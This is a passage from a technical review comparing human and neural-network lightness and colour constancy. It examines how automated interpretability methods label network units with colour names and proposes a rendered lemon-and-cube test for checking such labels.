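People and networks relied on almost opposite clues to judge lightness in the 2026 matching task described earlier, which had a reference patch in shadow and a second patch in lamplight. Flachot and colleagues tested nine people as well as networks. They analysed the results of seven people, leaving out one who had poor constancy in every condition and the first author, whose constancy was unusually good.

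Each patch lay on top of a cube. In one condition, the researchers chose the second cube's reflectance so that its top always sent as much light to the eye as the first cube's top. Suppose the reference patch has a reflectance of 0.4 and lies on a cube with a reflectance of 0.5, and the second cube receives twice as much light. Someone who matches the contrast between patch and cube will choose a patch with 0.8 times the second cube's reflectance. If that cube's reflectance is also 0.5, they will choose 0.4, which is the correct match. If it is 0.25, as in this condition, they will choose 0.2, which corresponds to no constancy.

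People's average Thouless ratio, the lightness counterpart of the CCI, fell from 0.32 in the complete scene to 0.09 when contrast became uninformative. Removing shadows and shading had little effect on it, and several people said afterwards that they had not noticed that shadows were sometimes missing. For the networks trained on rasterised images, the ratio did not fall significantly when contrast became uninformative, but it fell substantially when the researchers removed the shadows on the floor.

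The networks also had far more constancy than people in the complete scene, with a ratio of 0.79. The paper gives people's average there as 0.38 in one place, which is still much lower. The artificial scenes may have put people at a disadvantage. People saw matte shapes on a flat screen, without the highlights, movement or depth information of real rooms, while the networks had trained on many similar scenes.

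There was one notable similarity. In both people and networks, the logarithm of the matched reflectance changed almost linearly with the logarithm of the light on the second patch:

log r_m = (τ − 1)(log i_m − log i₁) + log r₁

Here r₁ and r_m are the reflectances of the reference and the match, i₁ and i_m are the amounts of light falling on them, and τ is the Thouless ratio. If the match receives twice as much light as the reference, and the reference has a reflectance of 0.4, a person with a ratio of 0.32 chooses a reflectance of about 0.25 and a network with a ratio of 0.79 chooses about 0.35. People and networks both correct for the light by a fairly constant proportion, but they use different parts of the image to do it.

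Flachot and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference. Sharp shadows from a single lamp were unusually reliable in the training scenes, and the networks learned from the true reflectance at every pixel, which people never see. People also need contrast for other tasks, such as recognising shapes. The researchers suggest training networks on richer scenes and on several tasks at once, or limiting the networks' capacity. No one has yet shown that any of these changes makes the networks rely on contrast as people do.

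The lizard network did lose constancy when the local surround became misleading, so not all networks are insensitive to local contrast. The two networks differ in training images, task and input. Both are forms of U-Net, so their designs are fairly similar, which suggests that training matters more than design.

### Lightness illusions

A similar network can seem considerably more human in a different test. In *A deep convolutional neural network trained for lightness constancy is susceptible to lightness illusions*, Patel, Flachot and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate reflectance in greyscale renderings of geometric objects, then tested it on classic illusions. In simultaneous contrast, for example, a grey square looks lighter on a dark background than on a light one. They also included versions in which dark paint or a cast shadow made the regions dark, and asked people to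 match the same images.

The network's output changed in the same direction as people's perception for most of the illusions, including the argyle, Koffka and snake figures, but not for White's illusion or a checkerboard illusion. In White's illusion, grey bars that replace parts of the black stripes in a grating look lighter than identical bars on the white stripes, even when the bars on the black stripes are long enough to border mostly on white. Both of these illusions involve assimilation, in which a region looks more like some of its neighbours instead of contrasting with them. The network followed people's matches better than three classic models did.

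The network did better with unfamiliar images than the one the same laboratory tested in 2023, which failed a matching task with such images. The group's 2024 conference abstract *Lightness Illusions Through AI Eyes* covers convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Flachot and colleagues cite it as preliminary evidence that a wide range of network designs generate similar illusions.

Patel and colleagues favour a normative explanation, which treats illusions as a side effect of a good strategy for interpreting ambiguous images. Describing the study, York University gives the example of a grey square that looks lighter in shadow than an identical grey square in a bright area. If the square in shadow sends as much light to the eye as the other, its surface must reflect a larger share of the light it receives. A system that learns to allow for shadows may make the same correction when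 a shadow is only drawn.

The idea predates deep networks. In *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, Corney and Lotto (2007) trained small networks to estimate reflectance in artificial scenes of overlapping surfaces under uneven light. The networks showed both contrast and assimilation, but they showed White's illusion only when the training scenes were three-dimensional. Patel and colleagues also rendered solid objects, but their network did not reproduce White's illusion, so three-dimensional training scenes are evidently not sufficient.

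Networks trained on tasks other than estimating reflectance can also show these illusions. *A Unified Account of Lightness Illusions via Edge-Based Reconstruction of Natural Images* reports that networks that learned to reconstruct photographs from their edges alone reproduce lightness illusions. A match with human illusions therefore cannot show whether a network learned to separate reflectance from lighting or to fill in the areas between edges.

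### Colour categories and colour similarity

Other studies compare how networks and people group colours and judge their similarity under constant light. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (2022), de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues asked whether a network that had learned only to name objects also divided the hue circle into categories, as people do with red, yellow and green. They trained new output layers to classify colours and tested them on hues left out of this training. When they changed the training hues, the borders between the network's categories stayed in largely the same places. These borders agreed fairly well with those from a similar experiment on people.

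This result supports the idea that learning to recognise objects can contribute to colour categories without any training on colour names. Like the readouts in earlier sections, it concerns the information available to a trained output layer, so it does not mean that the network contains a unit for each category. The experiment also does not show whether a surface would stay in its category under a different light.

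Heidari-Gorji and colleagues cite *Divergences in color perception between deep neural networks and humans* (Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues, 2023), which found that convolutional networks and vision transformers judged colour similarity quite differently from people. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a network could put the border between green and blue where people do and still treat two greens as less alike than people would. Igali and Shamoi also found that agreement with human colour naming varied widely between networks and even between flat patches and shaded spheres.

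### From behaviour to mechanism

Even perfect agreement with people in these experiments would not show how a network reaches its answers. One system might compare the average colour of the office with grey. Another might compare the present colours of the office walls and furniture with stored records of how they look in neutral light. Both could identify the grey lizard in the baseline scene, and both would fail when the researchers repainted the surfaces to oppose the light. An unfamiliar office with a neutral average colour would distinguish them, because the first system would still work but the second would have no stored colours to use.

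The lizard network could well use memory of this kind, since its decoder learned the correct colours of the surfaces in both scenes. People may have reached similar scores partly by adapting, since they spent a minute in each light before choosing. The network has no such adaptation period and produces its answer in a single calculation, so the same drop in constancy can have different causes in people and in the network.

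Heidari-Gorji and colleagues' network outputs surface colours directly and resembles people more closely than methods that first estimate the light. They take this as support for the view that human colour constancy does not require an explicit estimate of the light. The experiments on people described in the first section already support that view, and the network adds little further support. For a matte surface, the light at a point can be calculated by dividing the image value by the reflectance, so a network that outputs reflectance may well represent the light in its hidden layers. The lightness networks of Flachot and colleagues use a single encoder for both reflectance and light, with a separate decoder for each. The methods that estimate the light also had no training on the virtual scenes, which could by itself explain their poorer match with people.

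A network's behaviour is even less informative when the network has been trained on human answers. Ponting and colleagues' networks, trained this way, predicted people's discrimination thresholds far better than any of 60 models based on simple colour statistics, but this accuracy is largely what they were trained to achieve.

Networks that perform similarly can also differ in their internal organisation. Among the networks that Flachot and colleagues trained in 2022 to name surface colours, several had high constancy, but only DeepCC arranged colours much as the Munsell system does. Differences in behaviour are more informative than similarities, because if two systems respond differently to the same images, and the scoring is sound, their calculations must differ somewhere. The opposite effects of contrast and shadows on lightness are therefore stronger evidence about mechanism than the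 similar effects of the pink leaf. The difference in calculation may still be modest, such as a different weighting of the same clues.

Finding out how the network works requires measurements inside it. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues note that double-opponent neurons may contribute to human colour constancy by encoding local colour contrast, and they leave open whether their network has similar units. A researcher could look for double-opponent units, hold their activations at an average value and repeat the lizard task. If the fixed leaf then stopped affecting the network's choices, but the network could still recognise colours in general, those units would have a causal role in its use of the local surround. Holding an equal number of randomly chosen units constant would show whether the effect was specific to the double-opponent ones.

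## Checking a unit's colour label against rendered surfaces

Researchers studying a network's units often start from a list that gives each unit a short label. Networks have too many units for people to study one by one, so programs write most of these labels, based on how the units respond to photographs. The meaning of a label such as "yellow" depends on how the program chose it.

### Labels from overlap with named pixels

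Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, labelled a unit by comparing the areas where it is active with areas that have a known name. They merged several collections of annotated photographs into one set, Broden, with 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and eleven colours. For each unit they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole set. The positions above that level are the unit's active area, M. If L is the area annotated with a concept, the score is

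IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

which is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one of them, counted over all the images. The unit gets the concept with the highest score, as long as that score is above 0.04.

This is a low threshold. Suppose the set has 200,000 pixels, of which 10,000 are yellow, and the unit's active area is about 1,000 pixels. If 500 of those are yellow, the score is 500/10,500, or 0.048, so the unit can be labelled "yellow" even though half of its active area is some other colour. A unit that was active only on yellow pixels would score 0.1, because its active area is too small to cover more than a tenth of them. A colour that filled more than about an eighth of all pixels could never pass, which may keep very common colours out of the counts.

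A program, not a person, named the colour of every pixel in Broden. The names come from van de Weijer, Schmid and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Color Names for Real-World Applications*, who wanted colour names that worked better on ordinary photographs than names learned from paint chips under white light. They downloaded 250 images for each of eleven names from Google's image search, although almost 20% of the images did not contain the colour in the query. They then fitted a model that treats each image as a mixture of colour names:

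p(w | d) = Σ_z p(w | z) p(z | d)

Here w is a small cell of CIELAB space, d is an image and z is a colour name. The mixture of names, p(z | d), differs between images, but the distribution of colours for each name, p(w | z), is the same for all of them. *NamedCurves* (2024) describes such methods as giving each RGB value eleven probabilities, one per name.

Van de Weijer and colleagues noted that the white balance of some images might be wrong, but they did not correct for the light because colour constancy algorithms often gave unsatisfying results. The names therefore describe image colour. For example, the program gives the same name to the matched grey and yellowish surfaces from the first section. A unit that followed surface colour perfectly would lose points on any photograph with a strong tint. Broden also has no concept for the colour of the light, so a unit that followed yellow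 light could only get another label, and "yellow" would be a likely one.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, give the number of colour units in each layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They counted only the 882 units, out of 1,376, that people could describe consistently. To check the labels, they showed raters 15 photographs with the unit's active patches highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. The phrase was either the program's label or a description written by a person.

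| Convolutional layer | Colour units | Share of the layer | Raters accepted the program's label | Raters accepted the human description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 of 96 | 38% | 44% | 92% |
| 2 | 45 of 256 | 18% | 53% | 80% |
| 3 | 44 of 384 | 11% | 55% | 82% |
| 4 | 19 of 384 | 5% | 42% | 84% |
| 5 | 12 of 256 | 5% | 67% | 100% |

About 11% of the units (156) were colour units, though Zhou and colleagues do not specify whether they classified them by the program's label or the human description. Raters accepted the program's label for 51% of these units (about 80) and the human description for about 85%. The program's labels are therefore unreliable even as descriptions of photographs, before anyone changes the light. However, they are not arbitrary, since Bau and colleagues found almost no colour units in a network that was trained to colour black-and-white photographs and never received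 colour as input.

### Labels from written descriptions

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the fixed list of concepts with free text. Their program, MILAN, takes the 15 images that activate a unit most, highlights the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 1%, and writes a phrase for what the regions have in common. It learned to do this from 60,000 descriptions by people, three for each of about 20,000 units. Among the candidate phrases d for a set of regions E, it picks the one with the highest value of

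log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The first term is high if people would probably describe these regions with that phrase. The second term favours phrases that people rarely use for other units. In an invented example, "yellow objects" has a probability of 0.02 for these regions and 0.01 for units in general, while "noodle dishes" has probabilities of 0.015 and 0.0001. With natural logarithms, the scores are −2.99 and −2.36, so MILAN would output "noodle dishes" even though "yellow objects" is more probable for these regions.

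MILAN's description of one unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer left out colour. A person described the unit as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", while MILAN's description was "Noodle dishes". Hernandez and colleagues attribute the error to unfamiliar concepts, since MILAN misidentified brass instruments as noodles. MILAN's formula can't be biased against colour words in general, because adjectives make up 19.8% of the words in its descriptions and only 9.4% in people's.

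Hernandez and colleagues report that adjectives fell from 24.3% of the words in people's descriptions for the first layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet to 10.2% for the fifth. They do not count colour labels, and adjectives can also describe shape, as "long" and "thin" do.

People also disagree about what a colour unit responds to. For one unit in the second layer of AlexNet, the three descriptions were "red objects", "bright red and yellow objects" and "bright glowing areas that include yellow". The first two refer to objects, while the third seems to refer to light. The photographs alone were not enough to determine which was right.

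Later programs rely on larger models. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the concept's score is the unit's average activation for those pictures. The language model is given the scores and proposes another concept, ten times in all. For example, it might combine "strawberry" and "cherry" into "red fruit". The search starts from the names of ImageNet's object classes, which probably steers it towards objects and away from plain colours.

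### Four meanings of "yellow"

A unit labelled "yellow" might respond to yellow pixels (image colour), yellow paint (surface colour) or yellow light (the colour of the light). It might also respond to the shape or texture of objects that are usually yellow, such as lemons.

All four kinds of unit could be highly active on photographs of lemons, though a unit that follows yellow light would need the lemons to be in yellow light, such as in a lamplit kitchen. A rendered test can separate the four kinds with eight scenes, one for each combination of object (lemon or cube), paint (yellow or blue) and light (neutral or yellow).

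The yellow paint and light can be the same as in the first section. Suppose the blue paint reflects 0.25, 0.28 and 0.50 of the light in the long, middle and short bands. In yellow light its pixel values are about 0.25 in every channel, so the blue object looks grey in the image. A unit that responds to yellow pixels would therefore show the same pattern across all eight scenes as one that responds to yellow paint. Adding a grey cube distinguishes the two, because a grey cube in yellow light has the same pixel values as a yellow cube in neutral light.

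| Scene | Yellow pixels | Yellow paint | Yellow light | Usually yellow objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow lemon, neutral light | High | High | Low | High |
| Yellow lemon, yellow light | High | High | High | High |
| Blue lemon, neutral light | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Blue lemon, yellow light | Low | Low | High | High |
| Yellow cube, neutral light | High | High | Low | Low |
| Yellow cube, yellow light | High | High | High | Low |
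| Blue cube, neutral light | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Blue cube, yellow light | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Grey cube, neutral light | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Grey cube, yellow light | High | Low | High | Low |

A real unit may not match any column exactly. For example, if a unit is active for the yellow lemon in both lights but not for the blue lemon or the yellow cube, it responds only to the colour and shape together, and "yellow lemon" would be a better label.

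### A rule for rejecting the label

The researcher should set the rule for judging the label before recording any activations, and average each scene over many positions and camera angles. The researcher first compares the cubes in neutral light, and rejects "yellow" if the yellow cube does not activate the unit reliably more than the blue and grey cubes do. This excludes units that respond to yellow light or the shape of lemons rather than surface colour.

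The second step measures how much of the unit's response to yellow paint the yellow light can produce on its own:

k = [A(grey, yellow light) − A(grey, neutral light)] / [A(yellow, neutral light) − A(grey, neutral light)]

where A is the average activation for a cube of that colour in that light. A unit that follows yellow pixels has a k of 1, and one that follows yellow paint has a k of 0. For the invented units A and B in the section on separating surface from light, k is 0.14 and 1. If the whole confidence interval for k lies above 0.5, the researcher rejects the claim that the unit responds to yellow surfaces and changes the label to "yellow pixels". If the whole interval lies below 0.5, the claim survives. If the interval includes 0.5, the test has not settled the matter. The cut-off of 0.5 is only a convention, so the researcher should publish k as well as the verdict.

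The third step compares the unit's responses to the yellow lemon and the yellow cube. If the lemon activates the unit far more, the label should mention the object. This step should also include bananas and other typically yellow things, because a unit that doesn't respond to lemons might still respond to bananas.

A unit whose label passes all three steps could still be responding to colour edges, so the researcher would also have to repaint the wall, as described earlier.

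### Why a wrong label can fit photographs

Photographs rarely contain the scenes that would show a unit's colour label to be wrong. If cameras have removed most of the tint of the light, yellow pixels nearly always come from yellow surfaces. Suppose that 95 of 100 yellow regions in a collection are yellow paint and five are grey or white surfaces in yellow light. A unit that responds to yellow pixels and a unit that responds to yellow paint will agree on 95 of them, so their overlap scores will be almost the same. It is uncertain how much of the tint cameras have removed from the photographs in the usual collections.

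Colours and objects also tend to appear together, so a unit that responds to the shape of lemons can be mistaken for one that responds to yellow. Broden leaves out concepts with fewer than ten examples, so the unit's true concept might be missing from the vocabulary, and "yellow" could be the best concept left. An object label can also hide a preference for a colour. For example, MILAN gave the label "Grass" to a unit that a person had described as "green animals and plants".

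Zhou and colleagues observed a similar ambiguity when they retrained an object-recognition network to recognise places. One unit initially detected white dogs, and its label then changed to "white", "crystalline" and finally "waterfall". Of the 117 units in that layer whose labels changed, 18 had old and new concepts of similar colour. Some of these 18 may have responded to much the same colour throughout, even though their labels changed.

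Finally, a label is based only on the images that activate the unit most. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for yellow surfaces, 9 for orange ones and 8 for white ones. If the collection has plenty of yellow objects, all of the top 15 images may be yellow, and a person would reasonably write "yellow". The label would omit that white surfaces produce 80% of the highest activation.

A label can do very well on tests of a unit's strongest activations and still be a poor guide to the rest. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested their labels with *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark that generates pictures of a label and compares the unit's activations for them with its activations for control images. The labels scored 0.95 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that the pictures of the label always activate the unit more strongly than the control images. The researchers also correlated each unit's activations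 with a second model's judgement of how well each image in the dataset fitted the label. By the scale given in their table, that correlation averaged about 0.05. They take this as evidence that their labels fit the full range of activations, because the competing methods did no better overall. A correlation of 0.05 is very weak support for that, although errors in the second model's judgements would also lower the correlation.

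One remedy is to also examine the images that a unit responds to least. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) does this with computer models of neurons in the monkey visual cortex. It describes the images that most excite and most suppress a model neuron, then generates new images from those descriptions to test whether the model neuron responds as predicted. If a "yellow" unit responded least to blue images, that would suggest that it compares colours, while a weakest response to dark or blank images would suggest that brightness matters as well. The lighting in the generated images is still unknown, however.

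### Published tests with controlled images

Several studies have used artificial images to test units or whole networks for colour. *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (2021) combined squares, circles and triangles with red, blue and green to check whether a network's filters represented shape, colour or both. This resembles the lemon-and-cube test but did not vary the light.

For CLIP, the main evidence about colour units comes from the images of coloured words described earlier. Some units responded to a colour whether it appeared in the letters, in the background or as a written word. Arias and colleagues call these units multimodal and were surprised to find them in the shallower layers, because earlier studies had found multimodal units only in deep layers.

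The design of the images limits the strength of this evidence. The word, the letters and the background always have three different colours, so yellow can appear only once in each image. A unit's scores for yellow letters, a yellow background and the word "yellow" therefore cannot add up to more than 1, and a perfectly multimodal unit would score about a third on each. That is well above the 9% expected by chance, but Arias and colleagues don't say what score counts as high. A unit in a shallow layer also receives input from only a small patch of the image, so its preference for the word "yellow" might come from a few strokes, such as the double l.

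When Arias and colleagues showed CLIP colour names in letters of another colour on white, its output matched the written colour for 81% of the images and the colour of the letters for 17%. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) replaced the colour names with made-up words, and CLIP then matched the colour of the letters about 78% of the time. But when the made-up word "zarp" was one of the possible answers, CLIP treated it as a colour. CLIP's apparent skill at naming colours therefore depended on the available answers, which is a reason to record a unit's activations directly instead of inferring them from the output.

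CLIP also tends to ignore black, white and grey. When prompted for the colour of a black, white or grey background behind a coloured shape, it gave the background's colour only 5% of the time and the shape's colour 93% of the time. If its units share this tendency, they may respond to a grey cube differently from cubes of other colours, so a test on CLIP should also include the matched comparison for other pairs of paint and light.

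Zaigrajew and colleagues came closer to testing labels by intervention. They used an image editor to remove the labelled object from a photograph and leave the rest unchanged. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the matching unit's activation close to zero. The editor sometimes failed to remove the object or added faults, which makes some of the results hard to interpret. The method also suits objects better than colours, because removing a lemon removes both its shape and its yellow pixels. The lighting in their generated pictures varies, but only through words in the prompt. A generator turns the words "yellow cube" and a phrase for warm light into pixels, and nobody can recover the reflectance or the illuminant afterwards.

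The shaded spheres of Igali and Shamoi come closest to a rendered test of colour in recent models, but their study did not test single units or changes of light. None of these studies checks a unit's colour label against rendered surfaces under controlled lights, and no other published test of that kind has been found.

### Objections to the rendered test

If a unit responds weakly to a rendered cube only because the picture is unfamiliar, a problem raised in the section on rendering, the weak response doesn't justify rejecting the unit's label. Arias and colleagues had a similar problem with their images of words, and excluded any unit whose highest activation for those images was below 50% of its highest activation for ImageNet. The same cut-off would work here. If no rendered scene brings a unit to half of its highest activation for photographs, its label should be marked "not tested"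 rather than "wrong". The comparison with photographs of real painted objects, also suggested in the section on rendering, would provide a second check for the units that matter most.

A unit may also respond to several features. Hernandez and colleagues show one that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, and a unit could likewise respond to yellow and something unrelated. Each colour step in the rule compares cubes with cubes, so a separate response to the cube's shape adds the same amount to both sides and mostly cancels out. But the test can miss a second feature that never appears in the rendered scenes.

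*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) describes a quick screen for such units, in which a model that takes images and text looks at a unit's top 20 images and judges whether a single feature explains them all. This would catch a unit whose top images show both dogs and cupcakes, but it would miss a feature that produces only moderate activations. It would also pass a unit whose top images are all lemons, although the judge could not tell whether the unit responds to the colour or the fruit. A more thorough control is to sample images from the whole range of activations, group them by content, and run the rendered test with a typical object from each group. If the unit prefers yellow in only some groups, "yellow" is only part of its label.

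"Yellow" is a fair summary of a unit that follows image colour for a programmer who wants to find yellow areas in photographs, and the pixel names in Broden only ever referred to image colour. The label misleads someone who reads it as a statement about objects and expects the unit to stay active for a banana in blue evening light or inactive for a white wall in lamplight.

A researcher can check whether the word "yellow" misleads people by asking those who know the unit only by its label to predict which of the ten scenes will activate it. Three groups see the same pictures, with a note of the paint and light in each, but one is given the label "yellow", another "yellow pixels" and the third "yellow surfaces". If the first group predicts the activations at least as well as both other groups, the short label doesn't mislead them. Otherwise, the researcher should use the longer label that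 led to the better predictions.
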